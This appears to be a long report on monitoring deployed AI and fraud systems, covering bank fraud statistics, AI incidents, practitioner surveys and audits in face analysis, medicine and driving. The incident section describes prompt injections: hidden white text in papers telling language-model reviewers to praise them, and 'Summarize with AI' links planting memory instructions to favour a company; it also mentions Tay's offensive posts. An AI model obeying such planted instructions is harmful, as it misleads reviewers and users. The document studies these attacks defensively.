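The bank has to allow 100 thefts to get this information. It can allow fewer by releasing a smaller share of the riskiest payments, say 10% of those that score between 70 and 80 but only 1% of those above 90. Each released payment then counts as 10 in the first group and as 100 in the second. This makes the estimate less precise, because a single theft in the riskiest group changes it by 100.

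Thieves could also exploit the random releases. If the bank makes a new random draw for each payment, a thief who sends the same blocked payment 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The bank can prevent this by making one draw per account and releasing only small payments.

### What British banks stopped and lost

The British banking association UK Finance publishes some of the most detailed fraud figures. It separates unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the customer makes the payment, from authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the customer into making it. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals attempted about £2.38 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025. Banks stopped £1.68 billion of it, or 70%, and criminals stole the remaining £703 million.

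The records for payment cards go back furthest. The table's shares are calculated from UK Finance's totals.

| Year | Card fraud stopped | Card fraud losses | Share stopped | Cases with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £986 million | £618 million | 61% | 1.8 million |
| 2019 | £1,008 million | £621 million | 62% | 2.7 million |
| 2022 | £974 million | £556 million | 64% | 2.7 million |
| 2025 | £1,333 million | £595 million | 69% | 3.8 million |

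Attempted card fraud grew by about 20% between 2016 and 2025, but losses fell by 4%. As a share of card spending, losses fell by about a third. Banks have kept cards safe enough for everyday use, and they refund almost all victims of card fraud. But after years of updates, criminals still succeed more than 10,000 times a day.

The average loss per fraud case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. UK Finance attributes part of the fall to one-time passcodes, which customers must enter to confirm some online payments. The figures reflect the combined effect of all the banks' defences, including passcodes, staff and warnings to customers, so they can't show how much the detection models contributed.

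### Deceiving the customer instead of the model

Passcodes have also led criminals to target the person who receives them. UK Finance reports that criminals often trick customers into revealing a code, then use it to make a purchase or to add the stolen card to a digital wallet on their own phone.

Losses from authorised fraud, in which the criminal doesn't need the card or the code, rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, while unauthorised losses fell from £784 million to £703 million. The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 authorised losses rose by 22% year on year, to £316 million, and unauthorised losses fell by 2%, to £343.5 million. Authorised fraud made up 48% of total losses in that period, compared with 35% in 2020.

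Banks stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in those six months, down from £870 million in the first half of 2025 (UK Finance, 2025). They stopped about 70% of the attempted total in both periods, so the fall suggests that criminals attempted less of this fraud.

UK Finance believes better detection is pushing criminals towards scams. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, since scams might have grown anyway as more people shopped and invested online. UK Finance also represents the banks, which want technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention. Criminals haven't abandoned the older methods either. Cases of unauthorised fraud through online, mobile and telephone banking rose by 38% in the first half of 2026.

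The types of scam have changed too. In 2020, more than half of authorised losses came from scams that redirected a payment, for example with a fake builder's invoice that gave the criminal's account number. By 2025, the share had fallen to under a quarter. Banks can now check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer entered, which exposes many false account numbers.

That check doesn't help when the customer intends to pay the criminal. Losses from fake investments, goods that never arrive, romance scams and advance fees rose 35% to £437 million in 2025. A victim who believes in the investment is likely to ignore a warning.

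These payments are also hard for a model to recognise. In the four-feature payment model, a €3,000 payment that a scam victim sends to a new account in the afternoon, from the usual device, scores only 55. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual. After one of these small payments, the payee is no longer new, and the €3,000 payment scores 25.

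Retraining could teach the model to recognise this pattern, but the bank first has to learn that the payments were fraudulent. Victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise they have been defrauded, so many of the losses that UK Finance recorded in 2025 probably came from scams that began much earlier. A bank that retrains its model every month may therefore be learning from scams that are several years old.

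## Incident reports and what practitioners say about monitoring

Unlike fraud totals, reports on individual incidents sometimes show who first noticed an attack and what the operator did next. The public record of three manipulations of language models is detailed enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter designed to write like a 19-year-old American and to learn from its conversations. Some users soon sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay posted similar ones. Microsoft deleted some of these posts and suspended the account about 16 hours after launch. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 times.

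Tay's offensive posts were public, and Microsoft's staff evidently knew about them before shutting it down, but it isn't clear whether an internal alarm or the public outcry alerted them. Tay posted about 100 times a minute on average, so nobody could have read every post before it appeared. At that rate, it would have posted about 6,000 times even if Microsoft had stopped it after an hour.

Two days after launching Tay, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). It blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

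Many of the offensive posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from users telling it to repeat what they wrote, though people often cite Tay as an example of poisoning. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay learned it. If it was built in, cleaner training data would not have prevented these posts, but a red team would probably have found the problem in minutes.

On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. Tay posted about drugs, then got stuck repeating one message several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft took it offline again. In December 2016 the company released a different chatbot, Zo.

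### Hidden instructions in research papers

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers have a language model write the review. Authors can exploit this with a prompt injection by adding instructions to praise the paper, written in white or microscopic text that a person won't notice.

The practice may have started in November 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine, when a scientist at the chip company Nvidia suggested on social media that authors who received harsh AI-written reviews could hide guidance for the model. Eight months later, journalists at Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before review. Most came from computer science departments, and The Decoder reports that the authors worked at 14 universities in eight countries.

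Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden prompts on the preprint site arXiv, but none on four other preprint sites. Three included instructions on which strengths the model should praise and which trivial weaknesses it could mention. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from each other.

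Lin considers 18 a lower bound, because authors could hide instructions in the version they submit for review and remove them before posting the paper publicly. A search for known phrases also misses any instruction worded differently. Lin mentions that job applicants have hidden white text in their résumés to deceive screening software, but gives no dates or outcomes.

The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned about hidden instructions in submitted papers only after they had decided which papers to accept for 2025. They then found such instructions in a handful of the accepted papers, according to ICML's *Publication Ethics*. They didn't reject these papers, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. Instead, they contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and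 board.

ICML had banned its reviewers from using language models, so it officially had no AI system to monitor. But Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. Of 100 leading medical journals, 46 banned AI in peer review, 32 allowed limited use and 22 gave no guidance.

It isn't known whether any of the hidden instructions changed a decision. In one experiment Lin cites, manipulation raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism, so their effect may depend heavily on how a reviewer words the request.

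Some authors defended the instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin replies that a real trap would ask the model for something recognisable that doesn't benefit the author, such as a review of a different paper. ICML makes the same distinction and compares an author who hides a request for praise to one who tries to bribe a reviewer.

### What the conferences changed

The conferences responded with new rules and hidden instructions of their own. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that ICLR, another machine-learning conference, formally classified hidden instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 policy. The organisers of ICML 2026 hid text in every submitted paper, instructing language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers drew the phrases at random from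 a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident.

The trap exposed 795 AI-assisted reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. After checking every case by hand, the organisers rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted. The true number of violations was probably higher, because Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap is easy to avoid, and it was publicly known for almost the entire review period.

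In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. That is far above the success rates that developers report for prompt injections against their newest models. One possible reason is that developers usually test for clearly harmful actions, such as leaking a password, while adding two odd phrases to a review looks harmless. If so, a model that does well in those tests might still follow a hidden instruction to review a paper favourably. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications would need to test for this kind of subtle bias separately.

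The traps catch reviewers who break the rules, but they don't stop authors from planting instructions. Lin recommends looking for these by extracting the text from the file and comparing it with what text-recognition software reads in an image of each page. White text appears only in the extracted text. Authors can't evade this check just by rewording the hidden text, but it would miss an instruction in ordinary visible text.

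NeurIPS, another large conference, also planted hidden instructions in 2026. Its organisers told The Transmitter (2026) that they couldn't discuss the details without making the method less effective. Sören Auer, a computer scientist asked to review eight papers for the conference, objected that setting such traps treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on.

### Links that change an assistant's memory

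Many AI assistants can save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. An attacker who gets a false fact into this memory can influence the assistant's answers for weeks.

Microsoft (2026) describes companies whose websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company when the user later asks for a recommendation.

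Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including some in health or finance and one that sold security products. Free tools let a website add the button as easily as any other plugin.

The researchers found the prompts by reviewing links in email traffic. The report doesn't mention any assistant flagging them. It also doesn't establish when the practice began, how many people clicked or how often a recommendation changed, though it notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft says it has strengthened the defences of its assistant, Copilot, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

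This attack is hard to monitor for two reasons. First, the planted request arrives as if the user had typed it, so a safeguard that separates the user's instructions from outside material may not recognise it. Second, there is little ground truth to check against. A customer will usually dispute a stolen payment, but someone who buys the second-best accounting software on an assistant's advice may never find out that the advice was manipulated.

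Microsoft gives companies a search of emails and chat messages for links with typical prompt wording. A seller could avoid this search by phrasing its prompt differently. The sample search covers one week of records and can go back at most 30 days, but a saved memory can last much longer. Microsoft therefore also advises users to check their assistant's memory and delete anything they don't recognise.

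Public databases of AI incidents can introduce mistakes. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies that wrote the prompts at more than 50, which is apparently the number of prompts.

### Why public incidents exaggerate what monitoring misses

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) assembled a larger collection of 36 public incidents and concluded that monitoring had missed 19 of them (53%), which might show how often monitoring fails.

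Bajaj defines evaluation blindness as a situation in which a system is failing but all its owner's measurements look the same as they would if it were working. The blindness is "incidental" if a known measurement would have revealed the failure but the owner hadn't set it up, and "structural" if no available measurement could have revealed it. The thief who splits €3,000 into four payments exploits incidental blindness, because the bank could have added up the payments to each new payee. An undetectable backdoor causes structural blindness, at least until the loans approved through it go bad.

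Ordinary software monitoring is particularly likely to miss manipulation. It checks whether a system is running, how quickly it responds and how often it returns an error. An assistant that forwards bank statements to a thief can pass all these checks. Measuring accuracy doesn't always help either. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five test periods while the variety of the agents' answers fell by a factor of 6.5.

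The incidents come from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, companies' own reports and the press. Bajaj calls an incident silent if no alert went off and someone discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The table gives the number of silent incidents for each type of failure, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
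|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as leaked personal data or invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Integration, such as prompt injection or out-of-date reference documents | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation, such as tests that don't resemble real use | 5 | 5 |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced change by the supplier | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure, such as outages | 4 | 0 |

Most of these incidents had no attacker. Integration is the only type that explicitly includes prompt injection, and it also covers ordinary faults. The cases Bajaj discusses at most length include a lawyer who filed six citations invented by ChatGPT, an Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy, and the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software rather than AI in the usual sense. One of the few named attacks is from February 2023, when users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal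 its hidden instructions. Bajaj classifies it as delayed rather than silent, with detection after 24 hours.

The 53% figure depends heavily on a few judgements. Evaluation failures are silent by Bajaj's definition, and without them the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled all the incidents alone. A second engineer reviewed a sample of 20 and agreed on the type of failure in every one, but that check didn't cover whether monitoring had missed them. Even if the 36 cases were a random sample of all incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 68%.

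Public incident reports aren't a random sample of incidents, and this matters more than their other problems. An attack that a monitor stops within minutes rarely leads to a lawsuit or a news story. Suppose AI systems have 1,000 incidents in a year, and monitoring catches 900 of them and misses 100. If 2% of the caught incidents and 20% of the missed ones become public, the public record will contain 18 that monitoring caught and 20 that it missed. Anyone who relied on this record would conclude that monitoring misses about 53% of incidents, when it misses 10%.

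The record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits manipulations that nobody discovered. Bajaj acknowledges that the collection favours severe, publicly reported cases. Researchers can use the incidents to learn how monitoring fails, but not to estimate how often it fails.

### What practitioners told NIST

People who run AI systems also see the incidents that never become public. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. Specialists from federal agencies attended the first workshop, 26 invited outside experts the second, and 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations the third. About 200 outside experts took part. Two of the researchers sorted the workshop comments and extracts from the papers by theme.

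Missing ground truth came up repeatedly, so it isn't only a problem for banks that wait for fraud reports. According to one reviewed paper, correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

Participants also found drift hard to detect. Some didn't know how to tell when a model was out of date, or how far its performance should fall before someone intervened. One asked what happens to drift monitoring when people respond to alarms faster. If the bank adds a blocking rule after every alarm, the rule changes which payments get through, and the monitor may register that change as more drift.

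Scattered logs make attacks harder to investigate. If a planted email causes a bank's AI assistant to send money, the email may be on one company's server, the record of the assistant's actions on another's and the payment in the bank's own system. An investigator needs all three to work out what happened. When employees use AI tools through personal accounts, their employer may have no record of what happened. ICML had the same problem with reviewers who used AI tools.

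Access to the model matters too. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A bank that buys its model from a supplier will often lack those samples too.

Participants said that organisations share too little about incidents. Some didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, rather than an ordinary software flaw. Companies have little incentive to report, and logs may contain personal data that they can't legally pass on. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage, a bias that also affects Bajaj's collection.

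An alarm is also of limited use if nobody knows how to respond to it. Participants said it was unclear what should happen after a monitor finds something unusual, and asked who was responsible for fixing it. Bajaj suggests giving each system a failure budget, the number of failures, weighted by severity, that its owner will accept per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as three and a high-severity one as two. A system that makes important decisions, such as approving credit, may have one weighted failure per 1,000 requests.

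A credit system that handles 100,000 requests a month has a budget of 100 weighted failures. One critical and one high-severity failure would use 5% of it, although Bajaj's example mistakenly gives 50% and puts the system on warning. A budget makes it clearer how to respond, but it counts only the failures that someone has noticed, so an undetected attack uses none of it. An attacker who knows the limit could also cause 33 critical failures a month without exceeding it.

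Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views but didn't measure how well any monitoring method works or how many organisations use one. The comments come from people who chose to attend the workshops. The workshops weren't recorded, so the quotations come from notes and the meeting chat. The number of comments on a problem isn't a measure of how much harm it causes.

Rao and colleagues also give outside attackers less attention than a study of manipulation would. The only barrier they list specifically under security is AI systems that behave differently when monitored. They treat incident reporting, which also matters for security, as a problem for every kind of monitoring.

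### How often to monitor

Workshop participants did not settle how often organisations should monitor and retest their systems. One asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and others asked whether to retest on a schedule or in response to events. One of the reviewed papers raises the question of when an organisation can stop retesting. The EU's monitoring duty doesn't set an interval.

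The answer depends partly on costs that each organisation can estimate. Suppose four gangs a year each find a way to steal €20,000 a day from a bank, a retest costs €5,000, and every retest finds any ongoing attack. If attacks start at random times, each lasts on average half the interval between tests.

| Retest | Yearly losses | Yearly cost of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | €1,200,000 | €60,000 | €1,260,000 |
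| Every week | €280,000 | €260,000 | €540,000 |
| Every day | €40,000 | €1,825,000 | €1,865,000 |

Weekly tests are the cheapest of these options. If a test cost €100 instead, daily testing would be best, which is one reason to automate as much of the testing as possible.

The quality of the test matters as much as its frequency. If each test had a 50% chance of finding the attack, the average attack would last three times as long and losses under weekly testing would rise to €840,000. If the test could never find the attack, as with a fixed test set and a new kind of attack, more frequent testing would increase costs without reducing losses. The calculation also assumes that the gangs can't predict the test dates.

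Retesting after an event, such as a new version of the model, avoids some unnecessary tests, but the bank has to know the event has happened. Bajaj describes a case from March 2023 in which developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 noticed that its behaviour had changed, although no update had been announced. They learned of the changes from each other on developer forums, about a week after the changes began by Bajaj's estimate.

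## Whether evaluation after deployment reduces harm

Retesting a system protects people only if someone corrects the faults found. In face analysis, medicine and driving, researchers and regulators have followed some faults from discovery to correction, and sometimes checked whether the correction worked. Almost all of these faults arose by accident rather than from attacks.

### From finding a fault to preventing harm

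Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to find tumours on scans, and the tool starts to miss more of them after the hospital buys a new scanner. For evaluation to reduce harm, someone has to notice the problem, and someone with the authority to do so has to switch the tool off or ask the supplier to correct it. If the supplier corrects it, the hospital has to check that the correction works on scans from the new machine.

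Weaknesses at each step compound. If a hospital detects 80% of faults, acts on 75% of those and succeeds with half of its corrections, it fixes only 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30% of faults. Checking the corrections reveals which ones failed. If the hospital retries those and half of the second attempts work, the share fixed rises to 45%.

Organisations can easily neglect to decide who has authority to act. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, urged buyers of AI devices to settle how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

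Even a successful correction may prevent little harm. If radiologists already catch most of the tool's mistakes, correcting the tool will save them work but prevent few deaths. Harm can also fall without any correction, for example if the hospital stops using the tool.

### How a study could measure the effect

The simplest study compares harm before and after monitoring begins. The comparison can mislead because organisations often start monitoring after an unusually bad period, when harm would probably have fallen anyway. New staff, new equipment and other software updates can also affect the result.

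A comparison group helps with both problems. Suppose ten hospitals start monitoring a diagnostic tool and their serious errors fall from 50 to 30 per 10,000 patients. At ten similar hospitals without monitoring, errors fall from 50 to 40. The estimated effect of monitoring is then (50 − 30) − (50 − 40) = 10 fewer errors per 10,000 patients, half the before-and-after estimate of 20. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without monitoring, which is more plausible if researchers choose at random which hospitals start monitoring.

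If every hospital wants monitoring, researchers can stagger its introduction. Twelve hospitals could draw lots for their starting dates, with three starting each quarter. Those still waiting would serve as the comparison group. If errors fell in each group soon after it started monitoring, a general trend probably wouldn't explain the drop.

Monitoring can also increase the number of errors recorded, because staff who start looking for mistakes will find more. A hospital's error count may therefore rise while its patients become safer, so the study needs a measure that doesn't depend on the monitoring, such as deaths or an independent review of patient records.

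### Public audits of face analysis

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) is one of the best-known studies of what happens after an audit. It followed up *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. In May 2017 they tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, on photographs of members of parliament. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

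The auditors sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions, IBM 66 days after the audit and the other two after about 190. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is each program's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest, in percentage points.

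| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The timing suggests that the audit helped cause the improvement, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their updates. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, dropping by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men barely changed, but they were already close to zero.

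The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is only weak evidence that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested their programs in 2017, so it isn't known whether they had improved as well. The researchers also didn't choose the audited companies at random, and Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit, so the audit had affected it too. The study therefore shows that the audited programs improved and that two others still had large gaps in 2018, but not how much of the improvement the audit caused.

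The companies may also have improved more on this test than on other faces. They didn't have the photographs, but the published audit contained enough detail for someone to build a similar set. IBM ran its own version and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the results in which its program was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. An auditor who relied on IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

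*Saving Face* (2020) found a similar pattern in a later audit of Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. By then Amazon had also released a new version after a public audit. Clarifai, the only one of the three that had not had a public audit of its gender classification, had notably larger disparities. This again suggests that audits help, although Clarifai may have been worse to begin with.

All three companies did worst at estimating age, where Amazon and Clarifai were slightly better than chance. Age may be harder to estimate, but corrections can also be limited to the task that auditors tested. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the program. According to *Two-Face* (2021), follow-up audits of commercial systems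 found that disparities persisted and that results varied over time, which is a reason to repeat such audits.

None of these audits measured harm to people. A lower error rate on portraits of politicians probably helps someone whose face a program would have misclassified, but it doesn't show whether, for example, fewer people were wrongly arrested. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on sales to police. Those decisions may have affected more people than the corrections did, but they followed mass protests against racism, so they can't be attributed to the audits alone.

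### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine has a longer record of outside testing. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic released a model that alerts hospital staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model before Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues published an independent test of it in 2021.

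*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises their results. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, only 12% of its warnings were correct, and its AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other tests, so in at least one setting the model did slightly worse than guessing.

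Epic released a revised version in 2022. One suspected fault in the original was its use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, since a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. The new version addressed such concerns and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. The revision followed outside criticism, but the criticism may not have caused it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the correction worked, using 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version sent warnings to staff while the old one only calculated scores in the background, so both versions scored the same patients at the same time. This is a much stronger comparison than testing the two versions in different years.

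The new version did better at all four sites, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With both versions set to detect 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Every site had adjusted the new version to its own patients, so the study can't separate the effect of the new design from that of the adjustment.

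The new model still produces many false warnings. At the University of Michigan, about 4% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients there, the model would flag about 188, of whom about 25 would have sepsis. It would miss another 16 patients with sepsis.

The sites also needed very different warning thresholds. To detect 60% of cases, Michigan had to send a warning at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait for a score of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have detected fewer cases. Hospitals therefore still need to test a correction that worked elsewhere.

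The warnings may also have made the new model look more accurate than it is. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other signs, staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. A warning can prompt staff to do both, which makes the warning look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites, so this effect was probably small.

By August 2025, three years after the new version came out, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Outside testing had found the fault and the supplier had produced a better model, yet patients at the organisations that had not switched did not benefit.

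Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure deaths, so it can't show whether the better predictions saved lives. A hospital could test that by introducing the new version to its wards in random order. A separate study would have to test whether continuous monitoring adds any benefit, because a prediction tool might save as many lives without it.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls show how often a device problem leads to formal action. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

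About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This route lets a manufacturer sell a device that is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and it doesn't require a prospective test on patients. Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as manufacturer type and medical specialty. Testing before release may therefore prevent some faults that monitoring would otherwise have to find.

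Lee and colleagues also found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved in November 2024, 20 of them after more than three years. When a recall is unresolved, nobody has formally confirmed that the problem is over, though patients may no longer be at risk, for example if a hospital has stopped using the device.

A company that monitors its devices closely may recall more of them than one that doesn't, so a low number of recalls doesn't prove that devices are safe. Companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that their devices have more users, who notice more faults.

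Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked which recalled devices also appeared in safety reports. They searched a US database of adverse events and manufacturers' safety notices published in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

| Where reports of a problem appeared | Devices | Recalled |
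|---|---|---|
| Both databases | 16 | 8 |
| European safety notices only | 25 | 7 |
| US adverse-event reports only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Manufacturers recalled 27% of the devices with a report in at least one of the two databases, ten times the rate for devices with none. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no report in either, so a regulator who investigated only reported devices would have missed them.

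The databases may be even less useful as an early warning than these figures suggest. European safety notices announce a manufacturer's corrective action, so some may cover the same action as the recall rather than warn of it in advance. On the other hand, Ren and colleagues matched reports by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed reports that used different names.

Many errors probably never reach such a database. ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine percent reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and didn't cover how many patients each error harmed, but the large share of unsure answers suggests that many healthcare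 organisations can't reliably detect these errors. ECRI has expanded its own reporting network to cover AI, because US healthcare has no central system for counting AI errors.

Even if reports were complete, it would often still be unknown how much a device helps patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that there is remarkably little evidence of benefit to patients. If nobody has measured a device's benefit, monitoring can show that it still performs as it did at launch, but not that its patients are better off.

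### The FDA's plans for monitoring

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) recognises the limits of testing devices only before release, pointing out that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked hospitals and manufacturers how they monitor devices, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance declines. The document is about drift, such as a change in patients or clinical practice, and doesn't mention attackers.

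In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This could include periodic benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs and checks for declining performance. Lenz, who advises on medical-device regulation, notes that the agency has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

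The trade-off makes sense only if monitoring leads to timely corrections. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, so a device that was faulty from the start could affect patients for more than a year. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

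On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had hired it to build a system for tracking AI devices in use. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from their devices and publish a monitoring tool. It will also test some devices itself. The project should help hospitals detect faults, which they currently have no consistent way of doing. To show that the tool reduces harm, researchers would also have to compare patients' outcomes at hospitals that use it with outcomes at hospitals that don't.

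The FDA deals with attacks separately. AAMI (2026), a medical technology standards association, reports that the agency has recognised AAMI's guidance on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices. The guidance covers threats at every stage from data collection to maintenance, but the FDA's recognition isn't evidence that the guidance reduces successful attacks.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Regulators of driver-assistance software can count crashes, which are a direct measure of harm. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes in which such software had been in use, and began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed while the driver supervises.

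IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes. It learned little from more than half of them, because data were missing, Autopilot was off, someone else was at fault or the crash wasn't relevant for another reason. Among the rest, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes and many more with serious injuries. After also evaluating vehicles and studying how drivers behaved, the agency concluded that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings weren't enough for a system that needs constant supervision.

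In October 2023, NHTSA began meeting with Tesla about its concerns. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla then filed a recall on 12 December that covered every model with any version of Autopilot. The correction, which Tesla could send as a software update, made some warnings larger and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It also suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

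In April 2024 NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened another to find out whether the recall had worked, which it had reason to doubt. IoT World Today reports 20 more crashes since the update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA's own tests found no difference in when the driver warnings began before and after the update.

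Part of the correction also depended on drivers. Fortune (2024) describes a new function that slowed the car more noticeably to alert the driver when Autopilot switched off, but drivers had to turn the function on. The drivers who paid least attention may have been the least likely to choose extra warnings. Some changes were also easy to reverse.

The 20 crashes alone can't show whether driving became safer, because the crash rate also depends on how far people drove. If cars using Autopilot had one crash per 10 million miles before the update, 20 crashes in the 400 million miles after it would mean the rate had halved, while 20 in 100 million miles would mean it had doubled. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage since the update, among other data, in the request that accompanied its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

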